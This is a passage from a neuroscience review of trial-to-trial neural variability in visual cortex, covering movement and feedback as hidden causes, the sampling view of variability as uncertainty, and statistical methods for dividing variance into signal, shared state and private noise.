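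A lack of movement can't account for the drop, because the monkeys still fidgeted while they held their gaze, and movement explained even less on trials when they moved more. Other checks also pointed to the eyes. Cutting the eye region out of the video weakened the apparent effect of facial movement, and so did adding direct measurements of the eyes to the model. Body movements contributed almost nothing at any time. In one monkey, attention to the part of the screen that drove a neuron affected its activity roughly ten times as much as movement did.

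Talluri and colleagues think that changes in the retinal image caused by eye movements might also explain part of the mouse results. But Stringer and colleagues made six of their nine recordings in darkness, where eye movements don't change the retinal image, and these recordings did not differ from the ones made with a grey screen. Syeda and colleagues' finding that activity in mouse visual cortex follows movements of the face and mouth rather than the eyes also counts against this explanation. A real difference between the species is anatomically plausible, because areas that plan movement send substantial direct connections to V1 in mice but not in monkeys.

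Marmosets seem to resemble macaques. *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently* compares mice with marmosets on a treadmill, and Talluri and colleagues cite similar marmoset results as support for their own. *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that V1 activity followed the rhythm of the animals' gaze, but that this pattern largely disappeared without visual input.

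The studies of primates disagree about how much eye movements matter. Talluri and colleagues found that eye movements had a small effect compared with the overall variability, whereas Ressmeyer and colleagues found a large effect compared with the variability in firing rate. Part of the disagreement may come from this difference in baseline, because overall variability includes the randomness of individual spikes, which no measurement of the eyes could predict, and variability in firing rate excludes it.

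Timing can sometimes rule out a causal direction. Manley and Vaziri (2024), in *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish*, recorded about 16,500 neurons per fish while showing the larvae moving dots. Larvae tend to approach small dots and flee from large ones, but they often do the opposite or nothing. Seconds before a dot appeared, activity in two groups of neurons scattered across the brain predicted whether a larva would respond and which way it would turn. The turn can't have caused this activity, because the activity came first. More likely the activity reflects an internal bias. An experimenter would miss this bias by recording only visual neurons and movements.

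In mice, the timing is less helpful for telling whether movement or neural activity comes first, because facial movement predicts neural activity best with no delay and the relationship fades gradually over several seconds. A stronger test would be to block the movement, or silence the motor areas that connect to visual cortex, and see whether the variability falls.

### Signals from higher areas

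Hidden causes can also arise inside the brain, such as signals that higher areas send back to V1. Bondy, Haefner and Cumming (2018), in *Feedback determines the structure of correlated variability in primary visual cortex*, looked for them by changing an animal's task while keeping the stimulus the same. If noise correlations come from shared input on the way from the eye, changing the task should not affect them.

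Two macaques watched flickering patterns and reported which of two orientations each contained. The pair of orientations varied between sessions, such as 0 and 90 degrees in one and 45 and 135 in another. On some trials the pattern favoured no orientation, so the images were statistically the same in every task. Across 811 pairs of neurons, noise correlations were highest when both neurons preferred the same task orientation and lowest when they preferred opposite ones. The structure of the correlations changed with the task.

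Bondy and colleagues then fitted a model with a fixed part and a part that changed with the task. The model's predictions improved without the fixed part but lost about half their accuracy without the task-dependent part. When the same monkeys viewed the stimuli without having to judge them, the task-dependent pattern disappeared, and correlations depended mostly on how similar the neurons' preferences were.

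One explanation is that the monkey favours one orientation on some trials and the other on the rest. Feedback would then raise the activity of neurons that prefer the favoured orientation and lower the activity of those that prefer the other. Experimenters also can't hold the monkey's attention fixed. Denfield, Ecker and colleagues report in *Attentional fluctuations induce shared variability in macaque primary visual cortex* (2018) that changes in attention between trials add to the variability that V1 neurons share.

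Bondy and colleagues inferred the feedback without recording or blocking it. Their conclusion also covers only a small part of why some pairs of neurons are more correlated than others. They estimated that even a perfect account of the role of orientation preference would explain only 3.6% of the variance in the correlations.

A later experiment did not find the effect. Lange, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues (2023), in *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1*, trained two monkeys on a similar pair of tasks but switched between them from trial to trial, with a cue showing which one applied. The monkeys changed how they judged the stimuli, but the noise covariance in V1 did not change significantly. Training may explain the difference, because Bondy's monkeys needed several days to adapt to a new pair of orientations and then stayed with it for whole sessions. Lange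 and colleagues suggest that choice-related signals in early visual areas might come from perceptual learning in heavily trained animals. But learning can't fully explain Bondy's result, because the pattern disappeared when the trained monkeys stopped doing the task.

### Whether the hidden causes obscure the stimulus

Movement could strongly affect visual neurons without making the stimulus harder to decode. Stringer and colleagues tested this by showing their mice natural images between periods of grey screen. The same neurons responded to images and varied with behaviour, but the two kinds of activity formed nearly perpendicular patterns across the population. The behaviour-related patterns contained only 11% of the image-related variance, and 96% of that shared variance lay along one dimension, roughly the population's overall level of activity.

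They also trained a linear decoder to identify which of 32 images a mouse had seen. The decoder was wrong 10% of the time when it used 32 dimensions that carried only stimulus information, and 57% of the time when it used 32 that carried only behavioural information, which was no better than using dimensions chosen at random. Manley and Vaziri found something similar across the whole zebrafish brain, where almost all the dimensions that varied between trials were perpendicular to those that encoded the stimulus.

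Most of this variability is perpendicular to the signal, so it should be harmless to a suitable decoder. But the whole response to an image also grew or shrank from trial to trial, and facial movement partly predicted this scaling (a correlation of 0.61). The scaling preserves the relative activity of the neurons, which is enough to recognise an image, but it could cause errors in a decoder that relies on the strength of the response. The 32 images were also quite different, so this test would probably not detect differential correlations.

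In Bondy's monkeys, the shared variability ran along the signal direction. Across pairs of neurons, the task-dependent part of the noise correlation had a correlation of 0.61 with the product of the two neurons' response slopes, which is the pattern that differential correlations produce. A decoder with access only to V1 would do worse because of this variability. But if the fluctuations come from higher areas, those areas may have access to the signal they sent and could take it into account. The brain has no such record of noise that comes from the retina. The same pattern of correlations could therefore mean that information is lost if the noise comes from the retina, but not if it comes from higher areas.

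Some theorists expect feedback to produce this pattern. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* derives the pattern from the assumption that sensory neurons combine evidence from the eye with expectations the animal has learned from the task. The theory predicts how learning changes the correlations, but not what they look like beforehand.

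### Wrong calculations that look like noise

Jeffrey Beck and colleagues (2012) proposed that variability can come from the brain's approximations, a cause that filming the subject or recording more neurons would not reveal. Many perceptual problems are too hard to solve exactly, so the brain has to approximate, and its errors depend on the input. When trials that the experimenter counts as the same differ in some detail, the errors differ too, and they can look like random noise even if every step of the calculation is deterministic.

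An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the brain estimates the tilt of an object from two cues, its outline and its surface texture. Because of small differences between images, the outline gives an estimate with a variance of 1 and the texture gives one with a variance of 9. The best combination puts a weight of 0.9 on the outline and 0.1 on the texture, and the variance of the result is

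0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9

If the brain simply averages the two cues, the variance is

0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5

The extra 1.6 comes from using the wrong weights, and adding neurons that use the same weights would not remove it. An experimenter who assumed that the brain used the best weights would mistake the extra 1.6 for internal noise.

The argument only works if the input varies. If the image and the state of the brain were exactly the same, a deterministic calculation would give the same answer, however bad the calculation was. The argument therefore applies best to experiments in which "the same stimulus" means the same direction or orientation but a fresh pattern of dots or pixels on each trial, as in Bondy's task. One way to check is to replay exactly the same images, as Lange and colleagues did with one of their monkeys. With the other monkey, they paired identical stimuli in some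 sessions. Using identical images made no significant difference to their results, but their experiment was not a test of Beck's theory, and small eye movements would still have changed what reached the retina.

### How much remains unexplained

Akella and colleagues combined many of the suspected causes in one model. They used the local field potential to sort each recording into three recurring cortical states, each lasting about 1.5 seconds on average. In one state, fast oscillations dominated, and the mice moved more and had larger pupils. The mice were mostly at rest in another state, which was dominated by slow oscillations. The states alone accounted for only 3% of the variability of single neurons and 6% of the variability of the population average.

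Within each state, the model then predicted activity from three groups of variables: features of the movie, the mouse's behaviour, and internal brain activity (the local field potential and the average activity of neighbouring visual areas).

| Predictors | Variance explained, single neurons | Variance explained, population average |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | 20% | 23% |
| Behaviour | 12% | 19% |
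| Internal brain activity | 12% | 41% |
| All three | 27% | 53% |

The groups overlap, so their separate rows add up to more than the total. The percentages are shares of all the variance in single-trial activity, including the part the movie produced, rather than shares of trial-to-trial variability alone. The table therefore does not show that hidden causes explain 27% of a neuron's noise.

Population averages are easier to predict than single neurons partly because averaging reduces private noise. Suppose a neuron's expected spike count in each tenth of a second averages 1 and fluctuates with a variance of 0.25. If its spikes follow a Poisson process, they add a further variance of 1, so perfect knowledge of the rate would explain only 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the variance in its spike counts. In the average of 100 neurons with the same fluctuating rate and independent spiking, the added variance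 falls to 0.01, and perfect knowledge of the rate would explain 0.25/0.26 = 96%.

The 73% that the model leaves unexplained in single neurons could therefore be largely private noise, although the model can't establish this. Private noise is a less convincing explanation for the 47% left unexplained in the population average. Akella and colleagues averaged over roughly 50 neurons per area, so some of that 47% probably comes from shared fluctuations that their variables did not capture.

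Some of the variance counted as explained still has no known cause. When slow oscillations dominated, the stimulus and behaviour together explained 16% of the variance in the population average, and internal brain activity added 39 percentage points. That added share shows that the areas were fluctuating together, but not why. Similarly, Stringer and colleagues found that the mouse's facial movements did not explain about two-thirds of the reliable variance in visual cortex, even though separate groups of neurons shared it. They suggest that this variance might reflect movements of the rest of the body, or internal states such as motivation.

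## The view that variability does useful work

A fluctuation with a known cause may or may not help the animal. The best-developed account of how it might help is that variability expresses uncertainty. A dark patch on a pavement could be a shadow or a stain, and an animal should know how likely each one is. Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2003), in *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior*, proposed that the brain represents such probabilities by sampling. In their proposal, the activity of a population at each moment is one random draw from the possible causes of the image, with likelier causes drawn more often.

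### Perception as a series of draws

Suppose 60% of dark patches are shadows and 40% are stains, and soft edges are twice as common on shadows. If a patch has a soft edge, the odds that it is a shadow are 1.5 × 2 = 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Statisticians call the 60% the prior, because it applies before anyone looks at the patch, and the 75% the posterior. A neural population that samples from the posterior would produce its "shadow" pattern about 75% of the time and its "stain" pattern otherwise. An experimenter who averaged over trials would get a blend of the two patterns and count the switching as noise.

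Engineers use the same method, known as Monte Carlo sampling, when a distribution is too complicated to calculate exactly. It needs a source of randomness, which unreliable synapses could supply. The sampling view is therefore compatible with physical noise in neurons, but on this view the noise is not merely a hindrance.

But sampling takes time. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a neuron's voltage provides a new draw about every 20 milliseconds. Ten draws would take 200 milliseconds and estimate the 75% with a typical error of 14 percentage points. The brain could go faster if many neurons represented the same variable, because they would provide several draws at once. Hoyer and Hyvärinen also considered this, but saw weak evidence against it in ambiguous figures such as the Necker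 cube, a line drawing that people see first one way and then the other. If the brain represented the whole distribution at once, people should be able to see both versions together.

Most visual features have a strength, and uncertainty about a strength is the width of a distribution. In the model that Orbán and colleagues built, V1 assumes that an image is a sum of features, each with its own strength, multiplied by the overall contrast, plus noise. With a single feature, this becomes

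y = zx + noise

where y is the image measurement, z is the contrast and x is the strength of the feature. Let x have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of 1. The posterior for x then has a mean of zy/(1 + z²) and a variance of 1/(1 + z²). If the neuron's voltage is a draw from this posterior, it behaves as follows:

| Contrast z | Mean response when y = 2z | Variance over repeats of one image | Variance of the mean response across images |
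|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

As contrast rises, the image becomes less ambiguous, so trial-to-trial variability falls while the signal grows. With Poisson noise, variability would rise too, because the variance increases with the mean.

### What recordings from V1 show

Orbán and colleagues tested several predictions of this model. Changing the contrast of a pattern should change how variable neurons' responses are, but rotating the pattern should mostly change their mean response, since a tilted edge is no more ambiguous than a vertical one. In recordings from V1 of awake macaques, Fano factors fell as contrast rose, even with mean responses matched, and stayed constant across orientations. Showing more of a natural movie should work like raising the contrast, and in anaesthetised cats it did make responses more reliable. Orbán and colleagues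 set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images and tuned only three to neural recordings, so they had little freedom to make the model match the data.

With nothing on the screen, contrast is zero and the draws come from the prior. In every row of the table, the last two columns add up to 1, the variance of the prior. The view therefore predicts that spontaneous activity has the same distribution as responses pooled over many images, provided the brain has adapted to images of that kind. József Fiser and colleagues argued for this interpretation in a 2010 review. In awake ferrets, spontaneous firing patterns resembled responses to natural movies more than responses to gratings or random blocks.

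Sampling may explain why variance grows with the mean, which is one of the main reasons for treating variability as noise. Hoyer and Hyvärinen drew 1,000 samples for each of 50 patches of natural images and found that the variance of their 80 model neurons rose systematically with the mean response, though not at the rate seen in real neurons. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) later compared a model based on image statistics with recordings from macaque V1. Inference tuned to natural images accounted for the relation between variance and mean, and for how the surrounding image changes a neuron's variability.

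Variability could track uncertainty without being a series of draws from a probability distribution. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues, 2020) proposes that average responses encode the features of a stimulus, while fluctuations in gain (how strongly neurons respond overall) encode uncertainty about those features. The researchers manipulated uncertainty in several ways while recording from macaque V1 and the next visual area, V2, and found that gain variability tracked uncertainty largely regardless of its source.

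A third option is a probabilistic population code, in which the pattern of spike counts specifies the distribution without a series of draws. Orbán and colleagues argue that such codes tie variance to the mean and so can't explain their results. But according to *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, this kind of code and a sampling code can coexist in one system. If V1 neurons sample the strengths of image features in a simple linear model, their responses also form a probabilistic population code for orientation. An experimenter could therefore find either code, depending on whether the analysis is about image features or the orientation the experimenter varied.

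### The drop in variability at stimulus onset

Churchland and colleagues (2010) compared recordings from seven cortical areas in monkeys and cats. In every dataset, variability fell when a stimulus appeared, even when the mean firing rate hardly changed. Neuroscientists call this variability quenching. Sampling explains it easily because a stimulus replaces a broad prior with a narrower posterior.

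An attractor network can explain why a stimulus reduces variability without assuming that variability represents uncertainty. An attractor is a pattern of activity that the network returns to after a disturbance. Suppose that at each time step a network keeps a fraction a of its deviation from this pattern and receives random input with a variance of 1. The variance of the deviation settles at 1/(1 − a²), which is 5.3 when a = 0.9. If a stimulus strengthens the pull towards the attractor, so that a falls to 0.5, the variance drops to 1.3, although the random input hasn't changed. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* (Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2018) explains the patterns of variability in visual cortex by stable dynamics around a single attractor of this kind, whose position depends on the stimulus.

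Quenching doesn't require randomness. *Where's the Noise?* describes a deterministic network that learns from the sequences it receives. Its activity looked like a Poisson process, and its Fano factor fell when a stimulus arrived, with a larger drop for stimuli that had been common in training.

The sampling and attractor accounts can both be true, because sampling is a claim about what the fluctuations represent and the attractor model is a claim about how a circuit produces them. Orbán and colleagues don't commit to a particular circuit, and one of them, Máté Lengyel, also worked on the attractor model. But if networks with and without a sampling interpretation both show quenching, quenching is weak evidence for sampling. Quenching also depends on the stimulus. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* describes a recording from macaque V1 in which a grating 0.1 degrees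 wide made the whole population fire vigorously on some trials and fall silent on others, while a grating 0.5 degrees wide produced less coordinated responses. A sampling theorist could say that a tiny grating leaves more uncertainty about the stimulus, though few people would have cited this as a test beforehand.

### What training does to shared variability

Training is a better test because the theories predict different effects. If shared variability is noise that limits the code, the brain should reduce the part that looks like a change of stimulus (differential correlations) as an animal gets better at a task. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* derives the opposite prediction, that these correlations should increase.

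If a monkey expects one orientation on some trials and the other on the rest, feedback produces shared variability along the signal direction, as may have happened in Bondy's monkeys. But a monkey can have these expectations only after it has learned that every pattern belongs to one of two categories, so the correlations should grow with training. The derivation also covers ways of encoding a distribution other than sampling, so a positive result would support inference in sensory cortex without showing that neurons take samples.

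Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, tested the prediction over weeks of training. They recorded from V4, a visual area further along the pathway than V1, while two macaques learned to distinguish flickering patterns at 0 and 90 degrees and, in a separate training period, at 45 and 135 degrees. For each session they calculated the linear Fisher information in the real responses, and again after shuffling trials to destroy the noise correlations. They defined redundancy as the information in the shuffled responses minus the information in the real ones.

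Redundancy can rise even while information increases. For example, two neurons with independent noise might each carry 1 unit of information, for a total of 2. After training, each carries 2 units, but their noise correlation is now 1/3. Shuffling trials to remove the correlation would give 4 units, while the real pair carries 4/(1 + 1/3) = 3. Redundancy has risen from 0 to 1, even though the pair's information has risen from 2 to 3.

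That is roughly what happened in V4. Redundancy began near zero and rose in all four training periods, and it was higher in sessions when the monkeys' choices were closer to the best strategy (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.74). By the end, about half of the information in an average neuron was redundant. The real information also rose in all but one period, one monkey's training on 45 and 135 degrees, when the animal seemed to be checking for 135 degrees instead of comparing the two. Average noise correlations, the usual summary measure, showed no consistent trend and so would not have revealed the effect.

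At the end of most sessions, the monkeys also viewed the patterns without having to judge them. Redundancy during this passive viewing did not rise consistently with training. Late in training, it was significantly higher during the task than during passive viewing in three of the four periods, even though both measurements came from the same neurons on the same day. A permanent change in the wiring from the eye would not easily produce this difference. Liu and colleagues think that information spreads among the neurons through feedback from higher areas, connections within V4, or both. Redundancy also grew within trials, as it should if neurons add earlier evidence to what is currently on the screen.

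This sharing could help explain why single neurons in MT are often about as sensitive as the monkey itself, since each neuron may contain information from many others after training. But the results don't show that V4 as a whole became more informative. The main analyses used only 17 to 55 units, and in the model that Liu and colleagues simulated, small groups of neurons gained information while the full population of 256 lost some. Liu and colleagues also call the stronger correlations "mere byproducts" of spreading information, so on their account the variability itself may not be useful, even though the sharing is.

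Lange and colleagues' null result in V1 limits how far the V4 finding generalises. It isn't a failed replication, because they tested rapid switching between tasks instead of weeks of learning.

### Attention and the problem of the optimal decoder

In 2009, Marlene Cohen and John Maunsell found that noise correlations in V4 fall when a monkey attends to the part of the scene that drives the neurons. Other experimenters found the same, and estimated that the fall accounts for about 80% of the perceptual benefit of attention. *Optogenetically induced low-frequency correlations impair perception* notes that these estimates rely on assumptions about how the brain reads the population's activity. The same study tested whether correlations affect perception by using light to drive slow fluctuations in V4. Correlations rose and the monkeys became worse at fine discriminations, but faster stimulation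 did not impair their performance.

These results are puzzling if the brain reads V4 optimally. Most of the shared variability lies along a few directions, so a good decoder could ignore it, and removing it should make little difference. Removing it could even make decoding worse. In the earlier pair, where only neuron 1 responds to the stimulus, if attention lowered the noise correlation from 0.5 to 0.2, the best decoder's score would fall from 1.33 to 1.04. But the score of a decoder that adds the two counts would rise from 0.33 to 0.42.

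Ni and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the brain behaves more like the simple decoder because it needs one set of weights that works for many stimuli. Using recordings from monkeys' visual cortex and a circuit model, they compared decoders optimised for a broad range of stimuli with ones optimised for a narrow range. The broad decoders matched the monkeys' decoding strategy better and were more sensitive to correlated variability. Attention would then help by reducing fluctuations that such a decoder can't filter out.

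*Guided by Noise* (2025) proposes that the main direction of shared variability carries information from sensory areas to the rest of the brain. In recordings from several areas and tasks, this direction aligned with the stimulus features that mattered for the task and with the animal's planned action. The effect of electrical stimulation on behaviour also depended on how far the stimulation moved activity along this direction. Both findings suggest that the direction matters to the animal, but neither shows that random movement along it is useful. If downstream areas read activity along this direction, fluctuations along it should cause mistakes, which is consistent with the harm done by the light-driven fluctuations.

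Valente and colleagues (2021) came closer to showing a benefit. They imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice, an area that links the senses to action, while the mice located sounds or accumulated visual evidence. Correlations in the neurons' activity reduced the information that a decoder could extract about the stimulus, yet they were stronger on trials when the mice chose correctly. The mice seemed to rely more on the neural signal when different neurons, or the same neurons at different moments, indicated the same answer, which happens more often when activity is correlated. In a model with this kind of readout, the better use of the signal could outweigh the lost information for some strengths and directions of correlation. Agreement often goes with stronger evidence, which could have explained the result by itself, but the effect remained when they compared trials with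 similar amounts of decoded information.

Correlations might also be a signal themselves. For example, two neurons might each average ten spikes whether a target is on the left or the right, but tend to deviate from that average in the same direction when the target is on the left and in opposite directions when it is on the right. A linear decoder could not use these neurons to tell left from right, but a decoder that multiplied their deviations often could. *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts* (Kim, Panichello and Moore, 2026) reports correlations that change with the task condition in this way in macaque prefrontal cortex, though this doesn't establish that other neurons use the signal.

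### Predictions that could fail

Theorists can find a purpose for almost any pattern of correlations once they have seen it. They can say the brain is removing noise when attention lowers correlations, and sharing information when learning raises them. Comparing the real population with uncorrelated neurons does little to constrain these explanations, since Livezey and colleagues found that a population's correlations can be better than none and still be far from the best available.

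Variability can also change during a task without serving the task. In *Task-specific invariant representation in auditory cortex*, shared variability in primary auditory cortex became more aligned with the direction that best separated the relevant sounds when animals performed a task, but the changes in covariance did not affect the average improvement in how well neurons there encoded sounds. The study's explanation is that the shared variability mostly reflects feedback that adjusts how strongly neurons respond.

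A useful test of sampling would change how uncertain the animal should be while keeping the image, the eyes and the mean response the same. If sampling is correct, variability should rise and fall with the uncertainty. We would not expect this of noise from the retina or the synapses, and if eye movements or arousal cause the effect, it should disappear when experimenters account for them. Hoyer and Hyvärinen made a similar prediction in 2003, that helpful context should lower variability.

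Standard experiments are poorly suited to this test. In *The neural code of perceptual inference*, Shin (2026) points out that when all stimuli are equally likely, the best code for inference is also the best code for reproducing the input faithfully. Shin recommends combining ambiguous images with strong expectations, as in illusory contours, where people see an edge that isn't in the image.

The inference account predicts that learning a task increases shared variability along the direction relevant to that task. A general rise in arousal would not be expected to favour that direction, and if the brain were only learning to suppress noise, variability along it should decrease. The V4 results therefore favour the inference account over both alternatives, at least in that area. But they don't establish that the animal would do worse without the variability. To show that, an experimenter would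 have to reduce the fluctuations without changing the average responses, then check whether the animal became worse at its task or at judging how confident to be.

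## Methods that divide variance into signal, shared state and private noise

The dispute between these views would be easier to settle if experimenters could measure how much of a neuron's variability each one explains. Several methods estimate this, but two of them can give very different amounts of noise for the same neuron because they make different assumptions about what noise is.

### What repeated trials can separate

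All these methods build on the law of total variance. Let N be a neuron's spike count and Z anything that changes between trials, such as the stimulus. Then

Var(N) = E[Var(N | Z)] + Var(E[N | Z])

where E means an average and the vertical bar means "with Z held fixed". The first term is the variance that remains, on average, when Z doesn't change. The second is the variance of the mean count as Z changes. In the ten trials of the worked example, neuron 1 has a variance of 8 within each stimulus, and its two means, 10 and 20, have a variance of 25. The total is 33. (These figures divide by the number of trials instead of one less, which makes the sum exact. That is why they are slightly lower than the 10 and 37 given earlier.)

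The law holds for any Z, so the experimenter has to choose Z on other grounds. Adding another measurement to Z, such as pupil size, shrinks the first term or leaves it unchanged. Separating the signal from the other variance requires little more than independent repeats of each stimulus. To divide the remaining variance into shared state and private noise, the experimenter needs measurements of the other causes, recordings of other neurons, or an assumption about what one neuron's private noise looks like.

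### A gain that changes from trial to trial

Robbe Goris, Anthony Movshon and Eero Simoncelli proposed in 2014 that the private noise is Poisson and that any variance beyond it comes from a fluctuating gain. In their modulated Poisson model, the gain G has a mean of 1 and changes slowly enough to be constant while the experimenter counts spikes. If the stimulus would produce a mean count of m at the average gain, a trial with gain G has a Poisson count with mean mG. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so it is also mG. Putting G in place of Z, and writing v for the variance of the gain, gives

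E[Var(N | G)] = E[mG] = m

Var(E[N | G]) = Var(mG) = vm²

Var(N) = m + vm²

For a mean of 10 and a gain variance of 0.1, the total is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. Half comes from Poisson spiking and half from the gain. The proportions change with the mean:

| Mean count | Poisson variance | Variance from gain | Fano factor | Share from gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50% |
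| 40 | 40 | 160 | 5 | 80% |

The neuron is the same in every row. An experimenter who used a weak stimulus or a short counting window would find a Fano factor near 1 and might conclude that the neuron's spiking was a Poisson process.

The model fitted recordings from the visual thalamus and cortex of anaesthetised macaques much better than a plain Poisson process did. For one V1 neuron, the stimulus accounted for 47% of the variance, the gain for 47.5% and Poisson noise for 5.5%. Gain fluctuations grew stronger from the thalamus to V1, and again from V1 to V2 and MT. They were weaker in awake monkeys, but the model still passed a goodness-of-fit test for 294 of 307 MT neurons, compared with 28 for the plain Poisson model.

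The same reasoning applies to pairs of neurons. Suppose two neurons both have a gain variance of 0.1, their gains have a correlation of 0.4, and their Poisson noise has a correlation of 0.05. When both neurons average m spikes, their covariance is 0.05m + 0.4 × 0.1 × m². The measured noise correlation would therefore be 0.08 at a mean of 1, 0.23 at a mean of 10 and 0.33 at a mean of 40. This may be one reason laboratories have disagreed about the strength of noise correlations in V1, since a study that reported values near zero used short counting windows and had low spike counts.

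### How much the gain model assumes

The method attributes to gain any variance above the Poisson prediction. For the neuron with a mean of 10 and a variance of 20, that is 10. But if the neuron's private spiking is more regular than a Poisson process, with a variance of 5, gain actually accounts for 15. Repeating that one stimulus would not reveal the error. Using stimuli that produce different mean counts helps, because the Poisson part grows with the mean and the gain part with its square, but only if the gain variance is the same for every stimulus.

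A good fit also doesn't show that anything is multiplying the neuron's response. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, measured the voltage inside neurons and found that it varied little between trials. The threshold for firing turned this small, constant noise into firing-rate variance that grew with the mean.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because noise added to a neuron's voltage can act as a gain on its firing rate. Suppose the rate is an exponential function of the voltage V, and noise e adds to V. The rate is then exp(V + e) = exp(V) × exp(e), which is a tuning curve multiplied by a gain. Goris, Movshon and Simoncelli ruled out noise that adds directly to the firing rate, since it would contribute the same variance at every mean, but spike counts alone can't rule out noise that adds to the voltage.

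Other fluctuations don't fit a pure gain model. Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, needed both a gain common to the whole population and an additive offset that affected some neurons more than others. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists reports of tuning curves that shift sideways or change width. A sideways shift produces the most variance on the slopes of the curve and almost none at the peak, where a gain produces the most. Fitting a gain model to such a neuron would still give a value for the gain variance, but that value would be hard to interpret.

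The gain may also change within a trial, which the original model doesn't allow. *Continuous partitioning of neuronal variability* extends the model to a gain that varies smoothly over time. One of its reviewers suggested checking the division by averaging the estimated gain over trials. The average should be flat if the division has worked, and a regular rise and fall would mean that part of the response to the stimulus had ended up in the gain.

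### Split halves and the noise ceiling

Split-half reliability requires no model of how neurons fire. The experimenter splits the repeats of each stimulus into two halves, averages the responses in each half, and correlates the averages across stimuli. Noise that is independent between trials won't match across the halves, so any consistent agreement comes from the signal.

Suppose a neuron's true mean responses have a variance of 5 across stimuli, its noise has a variance of 20 on each trial, and each stimulus is repeated eight times. If the repeats are split into two halves, averaging the four trials in each half reduces the noise variance to 5, so the expected correlation between the halves is 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5. Averaging all eight trials reduces the noise variance to 2.5, which raises the reliability to 5/(5 + 2.5) = 0.67. The experimenter can calculate this second figure from the first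 without knowing the true variances, because doubling the number of trials changes a reliability of r into 2r/(1 + r).

This reliability sets the noise ceiling, which is the best score that a model using only the stimulus could achieve. Such a model could explain at most 67% of the variance in these averages, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.67 = 0.82 between its predictions and the averages. A model that explains 50% has therefore captured three-quarters of the variance it could explain. On single trials the ceiling would be 5/25 = 20%. If arousal affects the neuron, a model that also uses pupil size could exceed the ceiling.

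Cross-validated principal components analysis (cvPCA) applies the same idea to a whole population. Ordinary principal components analysis (PCA) finds the pattern of activity across neurons that varies most, then the pattern that varies most among those perpendicular to it, and so on. When applied to noisy averages, it doesn't separate variance caused by the stimulus from variance caused by noise. cvPCA finds the patterns using one half of the trials, then measures how strongly each pattern is present in each half for every stimulus. The covariance between the two sets of measurements estimates the signal variance along that pattern, because noise that is independent between the halves has an expected covariance of zero.

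Stringer and colleagues used cvPCA on mouse V1 and found that signal variance declined across successive patterns as a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the tenth pattern had about a tenth of the variance of the first. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar exponent in macaques, though from only 166 neurons.

These exponents may be biased because the patterns are estimated from noisy data, which shifts them slightly from the true signal patterns towards the noise. Comparing the halves afterwards doesn't correct that. According to *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Dean Pospisil and Jonathan Pillow reanalysed the mouse data with this problem in mind and found that two exponents fitted better than one, about 0.5 for the first ten patterns and about 1.2 after that. With an exponent of 0.5, the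 tenth pattern would have about a third of the variance of the first, compared with a tenth for an exponent of 1.

### Using other neurons instead of repeats

Stringer and colleagues used shared variance component analysis, which needs no repeated stimulus, to find activity patterns common to two spatially separate groups of neurons. Some patterns will match by chance, so the researcher identifies patterns in half of the time points and measures them in the other half. The covariance between the two groups in that second half is the reliable variance, and dividing it by the variance of the patterns gives the share of variance that is reliable.

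This method compares groups of neurons, whereas split-half reliability compares repeated trials, so noise means something different here. A burst of arousal that affects the whole cortex is noise across repeats but reliable across groups, while a response to the stimulus that occurs in only one neuron is signal across repeats but noise across groups. The estimate also depends on how many neurons the experimenter records, since a faint pattern is easier to detect when more neurons take part in it.

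Factor analysis models shared variability more explicitly. The researcher subtracts each neuron's mean response to each stimulus and assumes that the remainder is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus private noise. For a single factor with a variance of 1 and weights a and b, the covariance of two neurons is ab, and their shared variances are a² and b². In the worked example, both neurons had a variance of 10 under stimulus A and their covariance was 8. Equal weights of √8 give each neuron a shared variance of 8 and a private variance of 2. But weights of 3 and 2.67 also give a covariance of 8, with private variances of 1 for neuron 1 and 2.9 for neuron 2. Both solutions fit the variances and covariance exactly. Adding a third neuron that shares the factor would resolve the ambiguity, because three covariances would then determine the three weights.

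Models with more than one factor have another ambiguity, which recording more neurons doesn't remove. Williams and Linderman (2021), in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*, call it the rotation problem. A researcher can mix two factors into two new ones and adjust the weights to compensate, and the model will fit exactly as well. The researcher can therefore tell from the recording that there are two factors, but not that one is attention and the other is movement.

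Gaussian-process factor analysis adds the assumption that each factor changes smoothly over time. The researcher specifies how quickly the correlation between a factor's values fades as the time between them grows, for instance as exp(−d²/2τ²) for a gap of d. If τ is 100 milliseconds, values 50 milliseconds apart have a correlation of 0.88, while those 300 milliseconds apart have almost none. The model can then estimate how a factor changes within a single trial by pooling data from neighbouring moments. However, shared fluctuations faster than τ tend to end up in the private noise.

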